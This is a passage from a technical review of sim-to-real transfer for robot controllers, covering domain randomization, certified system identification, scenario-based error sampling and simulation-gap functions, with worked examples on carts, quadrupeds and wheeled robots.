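World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation and then run on physical robots. The company measures a real task, rebuilds it as a simulation, checks that the same actions have the same effects in both, and then varies the objects, lighting, physics and camera positions. It reports that robots routed cables, moved test tubes and picked pencils out of clutter for an hour each without human help. These objects are harder to handle than Tobin's blocks, but World Labs doesn't give the number of attempts. If a robot handled one object a minute and the attempts were independent, an hour without failures would rule out only failure rates above 4.9% at 95% confidence.

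Other researchers still find that policies fail without real data. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows such failures in inserting a peg, fitting a table leg, and walking on a slippery slope and on foam. Their method uses simulation to train a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions and how much progress each would bring. On the physical robot, they retrain only the part that predicts motion. They reason that friction differs between simulation and reality, but a peg's distance from its hole means the same in both, so the part that predicts progress can stay unchanged. Retraining took 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task. They also included bad actions in the simulated data, because a planner will otherwise exploit the model's errors, as happened with the missing wall in the first section.

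### A bound on the average

Chen and colleagues studied how much performance a policy can lose by training on a whole set of simulators instead of the real plant. They make these assumptions:

- The real plant is one of the simulators.
- Training finds the policy with the best average reward over simulators drawn with equal probability.
- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

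The gap is the reward that the best possible policy would earn on the real plant, minus the reward that the trained policy earns there. With M simulators and H decisions per run, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

A policy could lose up to H in total, so a bound that grows roughly with √H means the loss per decision shrinks as the run gets longer. The policy needs memory to achieve this because it has to find out which simulator matches the plant. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the gap grows only with the cube of log H. Chen and colleagues prove that, without that condition, there are sets of simulators for which every policy must lose at least on the order of √(DMH).

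The bound on a policy's shortfall on the real plant grows with the number of simulators. Suppose the plant matches one of M simulators, and some policy falls short of the best by at most C in every one. The policy with the best average then falls short by at most C on average. No shortfall is negative, so its shortfalls add up to at most MC, and the one on the real plant could account for the whole total. For continuous ranges, the bound is C divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the plant, plus a small term for the remaining difference. Widening a range that already includes the plant lowers this probability and weakens the bound. The robot hand gained from wider ranges, probably because the manually chosen ones had missed the plant.

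The bound is too loose for engineering, though real gaps may be far smaller. With 100 simulators and D = 10, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound becomes non-trivial only after 100 million decisions, which is about three months of continuous running at the robot hand's rate of 12.5 decisions a second.

The assumption that a policy can get from any state to any other is a bigger problem for safety because it excludes irreversible damage. No policy can get from a smashed cart back to a working one. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H. Their result therefore suits tasks in which a robot can recover from its mistakes while it learns which plant it is controlling.

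### A 99% score and a cart that always crashes

Suppose that 99% of the cart's simulated floors allow decelerations between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², and the other 1% are oily and allow only 0.5 m/s². The policy has no memory and brakes 3 metres from the wall. The cart stops in time on every ordinary floor, so the policy succeeds in 99% of the simulators. But the warehouse where the cart will work has an oily floor, on which it needs at least 4 metres to stop, as in the first section. It therefore hits the wall at about 1 m/s on every run.

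More simulated runs would only make the 99% estimate more precise. It is the proportion of simulators in which the cart succeeds. It would also be the cart's real success rate if the real floor changed from run to run with the same frequencies, but this floor doesn't change. Chen and colleagues' argument is consistent with the crash, because an average shortfall of 1%, divided by the 1% probability of an oily floor, gives a possible shortfall of 100%. A single physical trial would reveal the problem, but the cart would crash.

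Even training that works perfectly can produce this policy, which crashes on oil, because it can score higher on average than one that brakes earlier. Suppose a crash subtracts 1 point and every metre between the stopped cart and the wall subtracts 0.05 points. Braking 4.2 metres from the wall would prevent the crashes on oil, even with a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, and add 0.01 points on average. But it would stop the cart 1.2 metres farther from the wall on ordinary floors, which subtracts about 0.06 points.

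Worst-case training instead picks the policy that does best in its own worst simulator, and would choose 4.2 metres here. If the engineer can prove that this policy stops in time on every floor in the range, the proof covers the oily warehouse even if oil was rare in training. Testing a random sample of simulators can't prove this, because the sample can miss the oily floors. The extra caution makes the policy perform worse on ordinary floors, and worst-case methods have been hard to scale to complex robots.

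Neither approach guarantees anything outside the range. On a floor that allows 0.4 m/s², the cart needs 5 metres and hits the wall under both policies. A policy may still work outside the range, however. Akkaya's team put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had been part of training, and the hand still managed several moves each time. They did not measure success rates under these disturbances, and the training method gives no way to predict which disturbances a policy will survive.

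### Penalising disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tried to add a safety guarantee to domain randomization without the full expense of worst-case training. They give the policy a cost as well as a reward, for example one unit whenever the robot does something unsafe, and require the expected total cost to stay within a budget. Ordinary domain randomization can meet the budget on average in simulation and exceed it on the robot. As and colleagues prove how large the excess can be:

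real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average prediction error

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The prediction error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. Small errors add up, so with γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, an average error of 1 cm per step adds about 1 unit to the bound.

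Computing the prediction error requires data from the real plant, so As and colleagues use disagreement among simulators instead. At each training step, they simulate the same action in several randomly drawn simulators and compute the variance of the predicted next states. They multiply this variance by a constant λ and add the result to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid states where the simulators disagree. In simulated runs of a four-legged robot, disagreement peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

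They prove that if a policy keeps this increased cost within the budget in simulation, it also keeps the true cost within the budget on the robot. The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the worst prediction error, scaled as in the inequality. The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen simulators and on λ, and simulated data alone cannot show that λ is large enough. If every simulator lacks the same wall, they all predict that the cart will roll straight on, and the penalty there is zero whatever the value of λ. Rare conditions cause a milder version of this problem, since a set of eight simulators drawn from the floors above would include an oily one only 8% of the time. The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so it permits occasional failures.

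As and colleagues tested a small race car in five trials per policy and a four-legged robot in ten. SPiDR kept the average cost within its limit on both machines, while ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on hardware. SPiDR's more cautious policy also earned more reward on the car, because the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization kept overshooting its target. The four-legged robot never fell under SPiDR's policies but fell in most trials under another robust method. These results are encouraging for the penalty, but ten trials of one policy without a fall rule out only fall rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

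Tangri and Calliess later compared SPiDR with their own method, the test on recorded runs described in the first section. They used three tasks in which a second simulator stood in for the real plant. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on all three but earned less reward. Tangri and Calliess had tuned its penalty separately for each stand-in plant, which an engineer with no data from the real plant could not do. They also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify the particular policy it produces. Answering these objections requires measuring the physical system, either to certify a range for its parameters or to test the finished policy statistically.

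## Identifying a linear plant from data with a certified error bound

To certify a range for a plant's parameters, engineers have to measure the plant. In system identification, they apply inputs, record the response and fit a model to the data, usually producing a single best fit. A safety proof also needs a bound on the distance between that fit and the true parameters, because the uncertainty set has to be at least that large.

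*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) gives an example in which a close fit leads to a controller that fails to stabilize the real plant. The plant is x' = 1.05x + u + w, where x is the state, x' the next state, u the input and w random noise. Without control, x grows by 5% per step. Suppose the data give an estimate of 1.01 instead of 1.05, and the control objective heavily penalizes large inputs. The optimal controller for the estimated plant is then u = −0.0424x, which multiplies x by 0.968 per step in the model. On the real plant the factor is 1.0076, so x doubles about every 92 steps.

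An engineer who knew only that the number lies between 0.3 and 1.8 could avoid this by using the controller designed for 1.8, which stabilises every plant in that range but uses more control input than necessary.

### Random inputs, least squares and a robust controller

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, turned this idea into a complete procedure with a bound at each stage. Their plant is x' = Ax + Bu + w, where x now lists n state variables, u lists p inputs, and A and B are unknown matrices. The controller should minimise the long-run average of a cost that sums squared states and squared inputs.

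1. Excite the plant. The engineer starts N runs from rest and applies random, normally distributed inputs. Inputs that follow the state are less informative. If a one-dimensional plant x' = ax + bu + w always received u = −0.5x, the data would depend only on a − 0.5b, and countless pairs of a and b would fit equally well.
2. Fit A and B by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded next states.
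3. Bound the errors in A and B.
4. Design a controller with a low worst-case cost over every A and B within those bounds.

For the third step, Dean and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and once N is large enough,

error in B ≤ 16 (σ_w / σ_u) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N).

σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the inputs. The bound on A has the same form, but with σ_u replaced by a measure of how strongly the inputs and noise together move the state in its least excited direction. Both errors shrink as 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many runs. Larger inputs also help, if the plant can tolerate them. δ bounds the probability of an invalid model, which is a term in the first section's inequality.

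The formula's constants are so large that it is nearly useless for design. With three states, three inputs, 95% confidence and inputs no larger than the noise, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in B would take about 1.5 million runs. The number is this large partly because the proof uses only the last step of each run, to keep the data points independent. Dean and colleagues therefore estimated the errors in their experiments with the bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each and measures how much the fits vary. The bootstrap gives much smaller error estimates, but it lacks the formula's guarantee for a finite number of runs.

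Their numerical example has three states, each of which grows by 1% per step and slightly affects its neighbours, with one input per state. The cost function weights inputs a thousand times more heavily than states, so the optimal controller does little more than stabilise the estimated plant. After 60 runs, the controller designed for the best-fit model stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of 100 cases, and the design procedure gave no sign that the rest would fail. The robust design problem, by contrast, has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

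Fujinami and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same plant with 500 random seeds and added domain randomization, drawing simulators uniformly from the region consistent with the data. Robust control and domain randomization both needed fewer experiments than the best-fit controller to stabilise the plant. With more data, domain randomization matched the best-fit controller, while robust control still performed worse. Fujinami and colleagues also prove that robust control's performance gap shrinks as 1/N, improving on the 1/√N rate shown in the earlier analysis.

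They could not prove that domain randomization has an advantage when data are scarce. They also cannot rule out that a controller that performs well on average over the region performs very badly near the true plant, as happened with the cart on the oily floor.

### Keeping every parameter that fits the data

Set-membership identification assumes a bound on the noise and returns every parameter value that could have produced the data within that bound, instead of a single best fit. If the bound holds, the set contains the true value with no probability of failure.

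Suppose a plant's next state is x' = ax + u + w, where a is unknown and |w| is at most 0.1. In a first test, x = 1 and u = 0, and the next state is 1.15. Then a = 1.15 − w, so a lies between 1.05 and 1.25. In a second test, x = 2 and u = −1, and the next state is 1.25. Then 2a = 2.25 − w, so a lies between 1.075 and 1.175. The second interval is half as wide because doubling the state halves the effect of the noise on the estimate of a.

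The feedback u = −1.1x turns the plant into x' = (a − 1.1)x + w. For every a consistent with the two measurements, the factor a − 1.1 lies between −0.025 and 0.075, so the loop is stable. In the long run, |x| is at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.075), or about 0.108, for all of these plants.

*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) proved the first finite-sample rate for this method on linear dynamical systems. For common kinds of bounded noise, such as uniform noise, the width of the set shrinks roughly as 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for least squares. To see why, suppose every test of the scalar plant starts at x = 1 and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise above 0.09 excludes a candidate that is 0.01 too low. This happens in 5% of tests, so excluding that candidate takes 20 tests on average. Excluding a candidate only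 0.001 too low takes about 200. Averaging the measurements would take about 33 tests to reach a typical error of 0.01 and about 3,300 to reach 0.001.

In simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, the sets that Li and colleagues computed were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares. The proven rate worsens quickly as the number of states grows, but they did not see this in simulation and suspect that it comes from the proof.

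### A noise limit that is too low

Suppose the true a is 1.1 and the noise in the second test is 0.3, three times the assumed limit. The next state is then 1.5. The engineer still assumes a noise limit of 0.1 and so computes an interval that excludes the true a. The first test is the same in every row below.

| Noise in the second test | Next state | Values of a the second test allows | Values both tests allow |
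|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.075 to 1.175 | 1.075 to 1.175 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.25 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.0 | none |

If the noise is −0.3, no value of a fits the data, which shows that the assumed noise limit is false. If it is +0.3, the resulting interval for a is narrower than the correct one, so a appears to be known more precisely. An engineer who designs for the middle of that interval, using u = −1.225x, would calculate that |x| stays within 0.103. With noise of up to 0.3, |x| can reach 0.34 in the true plant.

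The resulting loop can also be unstable. If the −0.3 test were the only one, the engineer would believe a is at most 1.0 and might choose the weak feedback u = −0.05x. The true plant's state would then grow by 5% per step.

A generous limit is safer but keeps the set large. With tests at x = 1 and an assumed limit of 0.3 when the noise never exceeds 0.1, no test can exclude a value within 0.2 of the true a. A limit estimated from the data, as the smallest one under which some value of a fits every test, can be too small. For the first row of the table, this estimate is 0.017, which leaves only a = 1.133 and again excludes the true value of 1.1. Li and colleagues show that the estimate never exceeds the true limit. They add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and prove that the resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability. The margin depends on how often the noise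 comes close to its limit, which has to be assumed.

Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the basic method does not converge for it. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the noise at each step with a bound on its sample covariance, which measures its size over the whole record. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability rather than certainty, and engineers can use it directly to design a robust controller. Extreme values are the bigger concern for least-squares-style estimates. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) shows that a suitable estimator nearly recovers the usual bounds even when large shocks are fairly common.

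Other recent results extend to bilinear systems, in which the input multiplies the state, as when a valve setting multiplies a temperature difference. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) proves that set membership keeps its fast rate for these systems, needing on the order of 1/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error of ε. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds* (2026) derives parameter bounds for linear and bilinear systems from bounds on how well a fitted model predicts new data. It covers algorithms that minimise prediction error, whereas most earlier bounds depend on rewriting the algorithm as a least-squares problem.

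A robot's mass usually appears in several equations, and one common type of earlier bound could not handle such shared parameters. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) allows them and bounds the one-step prediction error at every state and input simultaneously. The equations may be nonlinear in the state, as long as the engineer knows their form and the unknown parameters enter linearly.

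### Nonlinear plants and assumed smoothness

When the form of the equations is unknown, engineers often use Gaussian-process regression. At each point it returns a prediction μ(x) for the unknown function f and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the data. The error bounds have the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The factor β depends on how smooth f is. The kernel, a formula the engineer chooses, sets how strongly the values of f at two points are related. The usual bounds require a number B that is at least the norm of f in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). Roughly, this norm is larger for functions that are larger or vary faster.

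Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine algorithms that tune a controller on the physical plant and try only settings that the bound marks as safe. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced β with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. They also argue that engineers cannot currently derive B from what they typically know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

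Data alone cannot supply B, the upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, because a function can always have a sharp bump between two measured points. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a B that is large enough with a stated probability. It assumes that the unknown function's norm and the norms of randomly generated functions are independent draws from the same distribution, which is hard to check for a single plant. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how fast the approximation error falls as samples are added. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows more kinds of noise but still assumes that B is known.

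Another option is to treat f itself as a random sample from the Gaussian process, as *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) does. This removes the need for B, but the guarantee then depends on the assumed distribution of functions. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds where safety must hold robustly, and describes finding B as a largely unsolved problem.

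Fiedler and colleagues instead propose assuming a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance. Suppose a controller setting has a measured score of 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the true score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, and any true score of at least 3 is safe. The setting's true score is then at least 4.5, so every setting within 0.75 units is also safe. Engineers can understand such a constant and sometimes derive it from physics. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest taking it from high-fidelity simulations, but then the guarantee depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the rate at which the real plant's performance changes.

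### When no parameter value is right

All these bounds hold only if the true plant belongs to the assumed class of models, which is the main objection to them. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.1x + 0.05x³ + u + w, and the engineer fits x' = ax + u + w. The estimate of a converges to 1.15 if every test starts at x = 1 or x = −1, and to 1.3 if every test starts at x = 2 or x = −2. In both cases, more data shrink the confidence interval around the estimate, even though no value of a describes the plant.

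With the first estimate, the engineer would choose u = −1.15x and expect x to return to noise level in one step from any starting point. In the true plant, ignoring noise, x instead grows from 5 to 6, then 10.5, then 57.

*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) makes the same point for controllers that receive only noisy measurements of the state. If the model class doesn't contain the true plant, the estimate converges to the best model in the class for the inputs used in the experiment, and the control cost may be very sensitive to the remaining error. In one example, the estimated parameter converges to the correct value, but the model is still wrong because the class fixes another entry at the wrong value.

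One way to check the model class is to test the residuals, the differences between the recorded and predicted next states. If the class is right, the residuals should stay within the noise limit and have no pattern that earlier states or inputs could explain. Adding tests at x = 2 would expose the cubic plant, since the model with a = 1.15 is off by 0.3 there. But a record with tests only at x = 1 and x = −1 would pass however long it was. A noise limit set too high can also hide the error. With a limit of 0.4 and true noise of at most 0.1, a = 1.15 fits the tests at both x = ±1 and x = 2.

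Another reply is to add an explicit term for unmodelled dynamics. Dean and colleagues point out that their robust design step needs only a bound on the size of the model error, so in principle it also covers errors that are nonlinear or change over time.

The allowance makes the proof weaker. If the engineer in the set-membership example allows an extra error of up to 0.2|x| at every step, the two tests are consistent with any a between 0.875 and 1.375, and u = −1.1x keeps |x| within 0.19 in the long run instead of 0.108. This allowance covers a term like 0.05x³ only up to |x| = 2. That may be enough, because under this feedback a state that starts within 2 of zero stays there, and the engineer can concentrate tests in that range. The proof fails if a disturbance larger than the assumed noise pushes the state beyond 2. Covering the range with tests is also much harder with a dozen state variables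 than with one.

There is still little theory for model classes that exclude the true system. In *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026) study this case for a finite set of candidate models. They prove a lower bound on the failure probability of any identification algorithm and an upper bound for one existing algorithm, but they still assume that the true system is linear and time-invariant. Fujinami and colleagues leave the question open for domain randomization, even though they consider tolerance of wrong models a key reason for its success in robotics. Engineers can avoid choosing a model class by sampling the simulator's error directly or by widening a model until it contains the recorded motions, but those guarantees also depend on which conditions they sampled.

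## Two mobile robots verified in simulation with a sampled error bound

Engineers can measure the error in a simple model's predictions without knowing the form of the plant's equations. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They took the largest error in a random sample, added it to the model as a disturbance, and tested controllers in this enlarged model before running them on the robots. The method doesn't assume a noise limit or a model class that contains the plant. But its guarantee covers only a single time step under the conditions of the sample, and a robot must run for many steps without crashing.

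### Replacing infinitely many constraints with a random sample

The method is an application of scenario optimization. Many design problems involve finding the smallest value that satisfies a constraint under every possible condition. The braking distance of the first section's cart, for example, has to be long enough for every floor, and no computer can check infinitely many floors. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing N conditions at random, solving the problem with only those N constraints, and bounding the probability that the solution violates the constraint under a newly drawn condition. The problem has to be convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable.

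They proved that the violation probability is on average at most d/(N + 1), where d is the number of decision variables. For example, with one variable, if an engineer tests the cart on 99 random floors and records the longest stopping distance, a hundredth random floor has at most a 1% chance of needing a longer one, because each of the hundred floors is equally likely to be the worst. The brake study in the first section used the same formula.

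An average over all possible samples doesn't reveal how likely one particular sample is to mislead. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded that probability:

P(violation probability > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent tries. The number d appears because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Campi and Garatti give the example of the narrowest straight strip that contains 1,650 random points. Three variables describe the strip (its slope, height and width), so d is 3. Whatever distribution produced the points, the strip contains at least 99% of it with confidence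 of about 99.999%.

With one decision variable, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the confidence that the violation probability is at most ε is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

This is the first section's zero-failure rule, applied to the largest of N sampled errors, which none of the sample exceeds.

Calafiore and Campi point out that the probability distribution both generates the sample and defines the probability of a violation. In their extreme example of what a sample can miss, a number x must be at least a million in one-millionth of all conditions and at least zero in the rest. The smallest x that always works is a million, but a sample of 600 random conditions would almost certainly give zero, which is too low by a million in those rare conditions.

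### From 600 measured errors to 40 hardware runs

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames used the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a robotics testbed at Georgia Tech, and a quadruped. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point with a position (x, y) and a heading θ that moves forward at the commanded speed v and turns at the commanded rate ω. After a time step Δt,

x' = x + vΔt cos θ, y' = y + vΔt sin θ, θ' = θ + ωΔt.

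The model has no mass, friction or legs. A separate walking controller on the quadruped turns each speed command into leg movements a thousand times a second, and the unicycle describes only the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample the error. The robot drives to within 0.1 m of a random point and receives a random speed and turning rate. One model step later (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot, 0.1 for the quadruped), the researchers compare its position and heading with the model's prediction. They leave the command running for a while afterwards so that successive samples are nearly independent.
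2. Take the largest error in the sample.
3. Enlarge the model by adding a random disturbance at every step, drawn uniformly from all disturbances no larger than that error.
4. Verify a controller by simulating it in random layouts. A run of up to 200 steps scores −1 if the robot hits something and otherwise scores the distance it covers towards a goal. The wheeled robot faces ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the quadruped five fixed ones.
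5. Run the controller on the robot in new random layouts.

| Evidence | Sample | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-step errors, wheeled robot | 600 | Error at most 0.198 in at least 99.5% of sampled steps |
| One-step errors, quadruped | 100 | Error at most the largest one measured in at least 97% of sampled steps |
| Simulated runs, each controller | 300 | No crash in at least 99% of simulated runs |
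| Hardware runs, wheeled robot | 40, all successful | Success in at least 92.8% of runs |
| Hardware runs, quadruped | 10, all successful | Success in at least 74.1% of runs |

The error bound passed a direct check on the wheeled robot. Akella and colleagues computed it from the first 600 of the 2,400 errors they recorded, and it exceeded the 99.5th percentile of the full set.

The simulated runs need a little more care to interpret because the researchers tried at least ten sets of controllers before settling on the final ones. A controller that crashes in just over 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without crashing. If an engineer tries ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. This concern is small here because the researchers also simulated the finished controllers in 20,000 random layouts, and the results agreed with the 99% figure.

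The hardware figures in the table come from the zero-failure rule and are much weaker than the simulated ones. Supporting the 99% figure on hardware would take about 300 failure-free runs, which the method is meant to avoid.

The wheeled robot's error bound of 0.198 is puzzlingly large. At its top speed of 0.2 m/s, the robot covers 0.0066 m in one step, a thirtieth of that figure. The error combines metres with radians, and much of it may be in the heading. If the robot were still turning at its maximum rate in one direction when the opposite command took effect, its heading would differ from the prediction by 0.21 radians. But the simulated disturbance also acts on position. If it were drawn from an ordinary ball of radius 0.198 at every step, it would typically move the robot about 0.12 m, which no controller could correct. The simulation presumably scaled the disturbance in a way that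 the published description omits.

### From one step to a whole run

The 99.5% figure applies to a single step. Adding up the risk over 200 steps, as in the first section for the cart's stops, gives 200 × 0.5% = 100%, so the one-step guarantee could hold even if every run had an exception. For the quadruped, the sum is 600%.

The true share of runs with an exception depends on how the exceptions cluster. If steps were independent, 63% of the wheeled robot's runs would contain at least one. If exceptions came in long bursts, such as whenever a battery ran low, as few as 0.5% of runs might contain them all. If they came at regular intervals, every run would have one. Measuring errors one step at a time doesn't show which case holds.

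An exception does not necessarily cause a crash, because a slightly larger error in open space does no harm and the controller can correct it at the next step. This is probably a large part of why the hardware runs went well, but the guarantee does not account for it.

More data would help, but keeping the chance of any exception in 200 steps below 1% requires a one-step rate below 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 samples without an exception. At ten seconds per sample, the robot would have to drive for a week. Alternatively, the engineer could treat a whole run as one sample and record its largest error. The largest value from 300 runs would then cover all the steps of a new run, with 99% probability and 95% confidence. But 300 hardware runs are also enough to test for crashes directly, without a model, so recording errors is worthwhile mainly if the engineer can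 reuse them for several controllers that drive in similar ways.

Earlier the same year, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared whole runs of a four-legged Unitree A1 robot with simulated runs. In each run they commanded a walking speed and scored the margin by which the robot's actual speed stayed within set limits over the next 1.5 seconds. A search algorithm picked the speeds at which the simulated and real scores seemed likely to differ most. It put the largest expected difference at 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees, with the values for grass and sand in between.

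The simulator's lowest expected score was 0.014, so the real robot's score in the laboratory could be as low as 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, which is a failure. The worst laboratory run did fail, with a score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the likely cause was the battery, whose voltage falls as it drains. Outdoors, the robot failed by slipping. The gap therefore applies to a robot on a particular surface and at a particular battery charge, and a value measured in the laboratory can't be assumed to hold on a ramp. The search algorithm's bound also requires a limit on the RKHS norm, a measure of smoothness, and this limit is hard to justify, as the previous section explained.

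Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, also sample whole runs, but in simulation. Their program trains a neural-network policy, tests it from random starting states and adds any failures to the training set. After each pass it enlarges the region of starting states and trains again. The final policies, one for a cart balancing a pole and one for a quadrotor, break their limits in at most 1% of simulated runs, with 99% confidence.

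These policies then worked on physical robots, even in the wind of a large fan. A quadrotor controller with a mathematical certificate failed in front of the same fan. Its certificate was based on a linear model without wind. However, the two policies from the first round of quadrotor training had also passed the statistical test, on a smaller region, but neither could complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken them outside that region. Curcio and colleagues leave a tighter link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

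### Disturbances that push one way

The third step of the wheeled robot's verification has a weakness that whole-run sampling does not fix. The sampled bound supports the claim that, with high probability, the robot's next state is one the model can reach under some allowed disturbance. To use that claim, the engineer has to show that the controller is safe under every allowed disturbance, but Akella and colleagues drew disturbances at random.

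Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and each step may shift it sideways by up to 1 cm. If the shifts are uniformly random, they mostly cancel, and after 200 steps without steering the robot is typically about 8 cm off course. If a misaligned wheel shifts it 1 cm to the left every step, it ends up 2 m off course. Both cases satisfy the same bound. Steering reduces both errors, but random simulation would almost never produce a constant shift, so it can't show that the controller corrects for one. Computing the reachable set, as was done for the cart in the first section, would cover that case. But a controller would have a much harder time passing that test, and with a bound as large as 0.198 per step, there might be no controller that passes.

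The sample is similarly limited because its errors came from random places and commands, while a controller that steers around obstacles chooses its own. It may combine full speed with hard turns far more often than a random draw would. If no combination of state and command comes up more than k times as often under the controller as it did in the sample, the exception rate is at most k times 0.5%, or 5% of steps for k = 10. Nobody measured k here, and no finite k exists if the controller reaches a combination that the sampling could never produce. Aguilar Martín's planner in the first section came close to this when it drove straight to the wall that random test runs had rarely touched. An engineer can check by measuring the errors again along the controller's own runs, if those runs are safe enough.

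### Error bounds that vary with state and input

A single number has to be large enough for the conditions in which the model is worst, which makes it too cautious everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced it with a simulation-gap function γ, which depends on the state x and the input u:

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) for every x and u.

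Here f is the next state predicted by a simple model, f̂ is the next state in a detailed simulator, and each component of the state has its own γ. The researchers run the model and the simulator from a grid of states with every allowed input. They then fit the lowest function, from a family they choose, that stays above all the recorded differences. To cover the states between grid points, they add an allowance Lε, where ε is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L limits how quickly the difference and the fitted function can change. For example, if the fitted bound at a grid point is 0.02, L is 7 and ε is 0.002, the difference nearby is at most 0.034.

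On a simulated pendulum, a grid five times as fine reduced the largest bound on angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. The authors describe their guarantees as 100% correct, which is true if L is a real upper limit on how steeply the difference changes. But they estimate L from data, and a finite grid can miss a place where the change is steep. No finite L exists at a collision, because the velocity jumps there.

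*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for γ so that nobody has to choose the family of functions. The bound still includes an allowance for the space between grid points, which can be the larger part. For a simulated robot whose wheels let it move sideways, the part of the allowance due to the network's slope was 0.17 m per step, while the network's largest output on the grid was 0.11 m.

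In 2024 the method seemed to work on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The controller based on the unicycle model alone hit an obstacle, while the one designed with the simulation-gap function reached its target. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports 44 collisions in 1,000 runs of a controller of the second kind, all from one starting state. The earlier method had treated the simulator as deterministic, but Gazebo can include random effects in the sensors and motors, so the same command does not always produce the same motion.

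The 2026 version repeats each simulated step 1,000 times and bounds the difference between the model and the average result. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start, which excludes collision rates above 0.3% for that start in that simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee, with a stated probability of 95.95%, is about the expected trajectory. This guarantee is weaker than the collision-free runs suggest, because the average path can pass through the middle of a gate even if half the runs hit the left post and half hit the right. The lack of collisions may be partly due to the larger bound on position, about 0.11 m per step compared with 0.06 m in 2024, since a larger bound keeps the robot farther from obstacles.

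Even the claim about the expected trajectory needs more than a bound on average one-step errors. Suppose a robot is equally likely to face east or north, and it drives 1 m. Its average final position is 0.71 m from the start, but a model that starts from the average heading, north-east, predicts 1 m. Because simulating from the average state need not give the average outcome, errors in the average can build up over a trajectory even when the bound holds exactly at each step.

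### One pair or every pair

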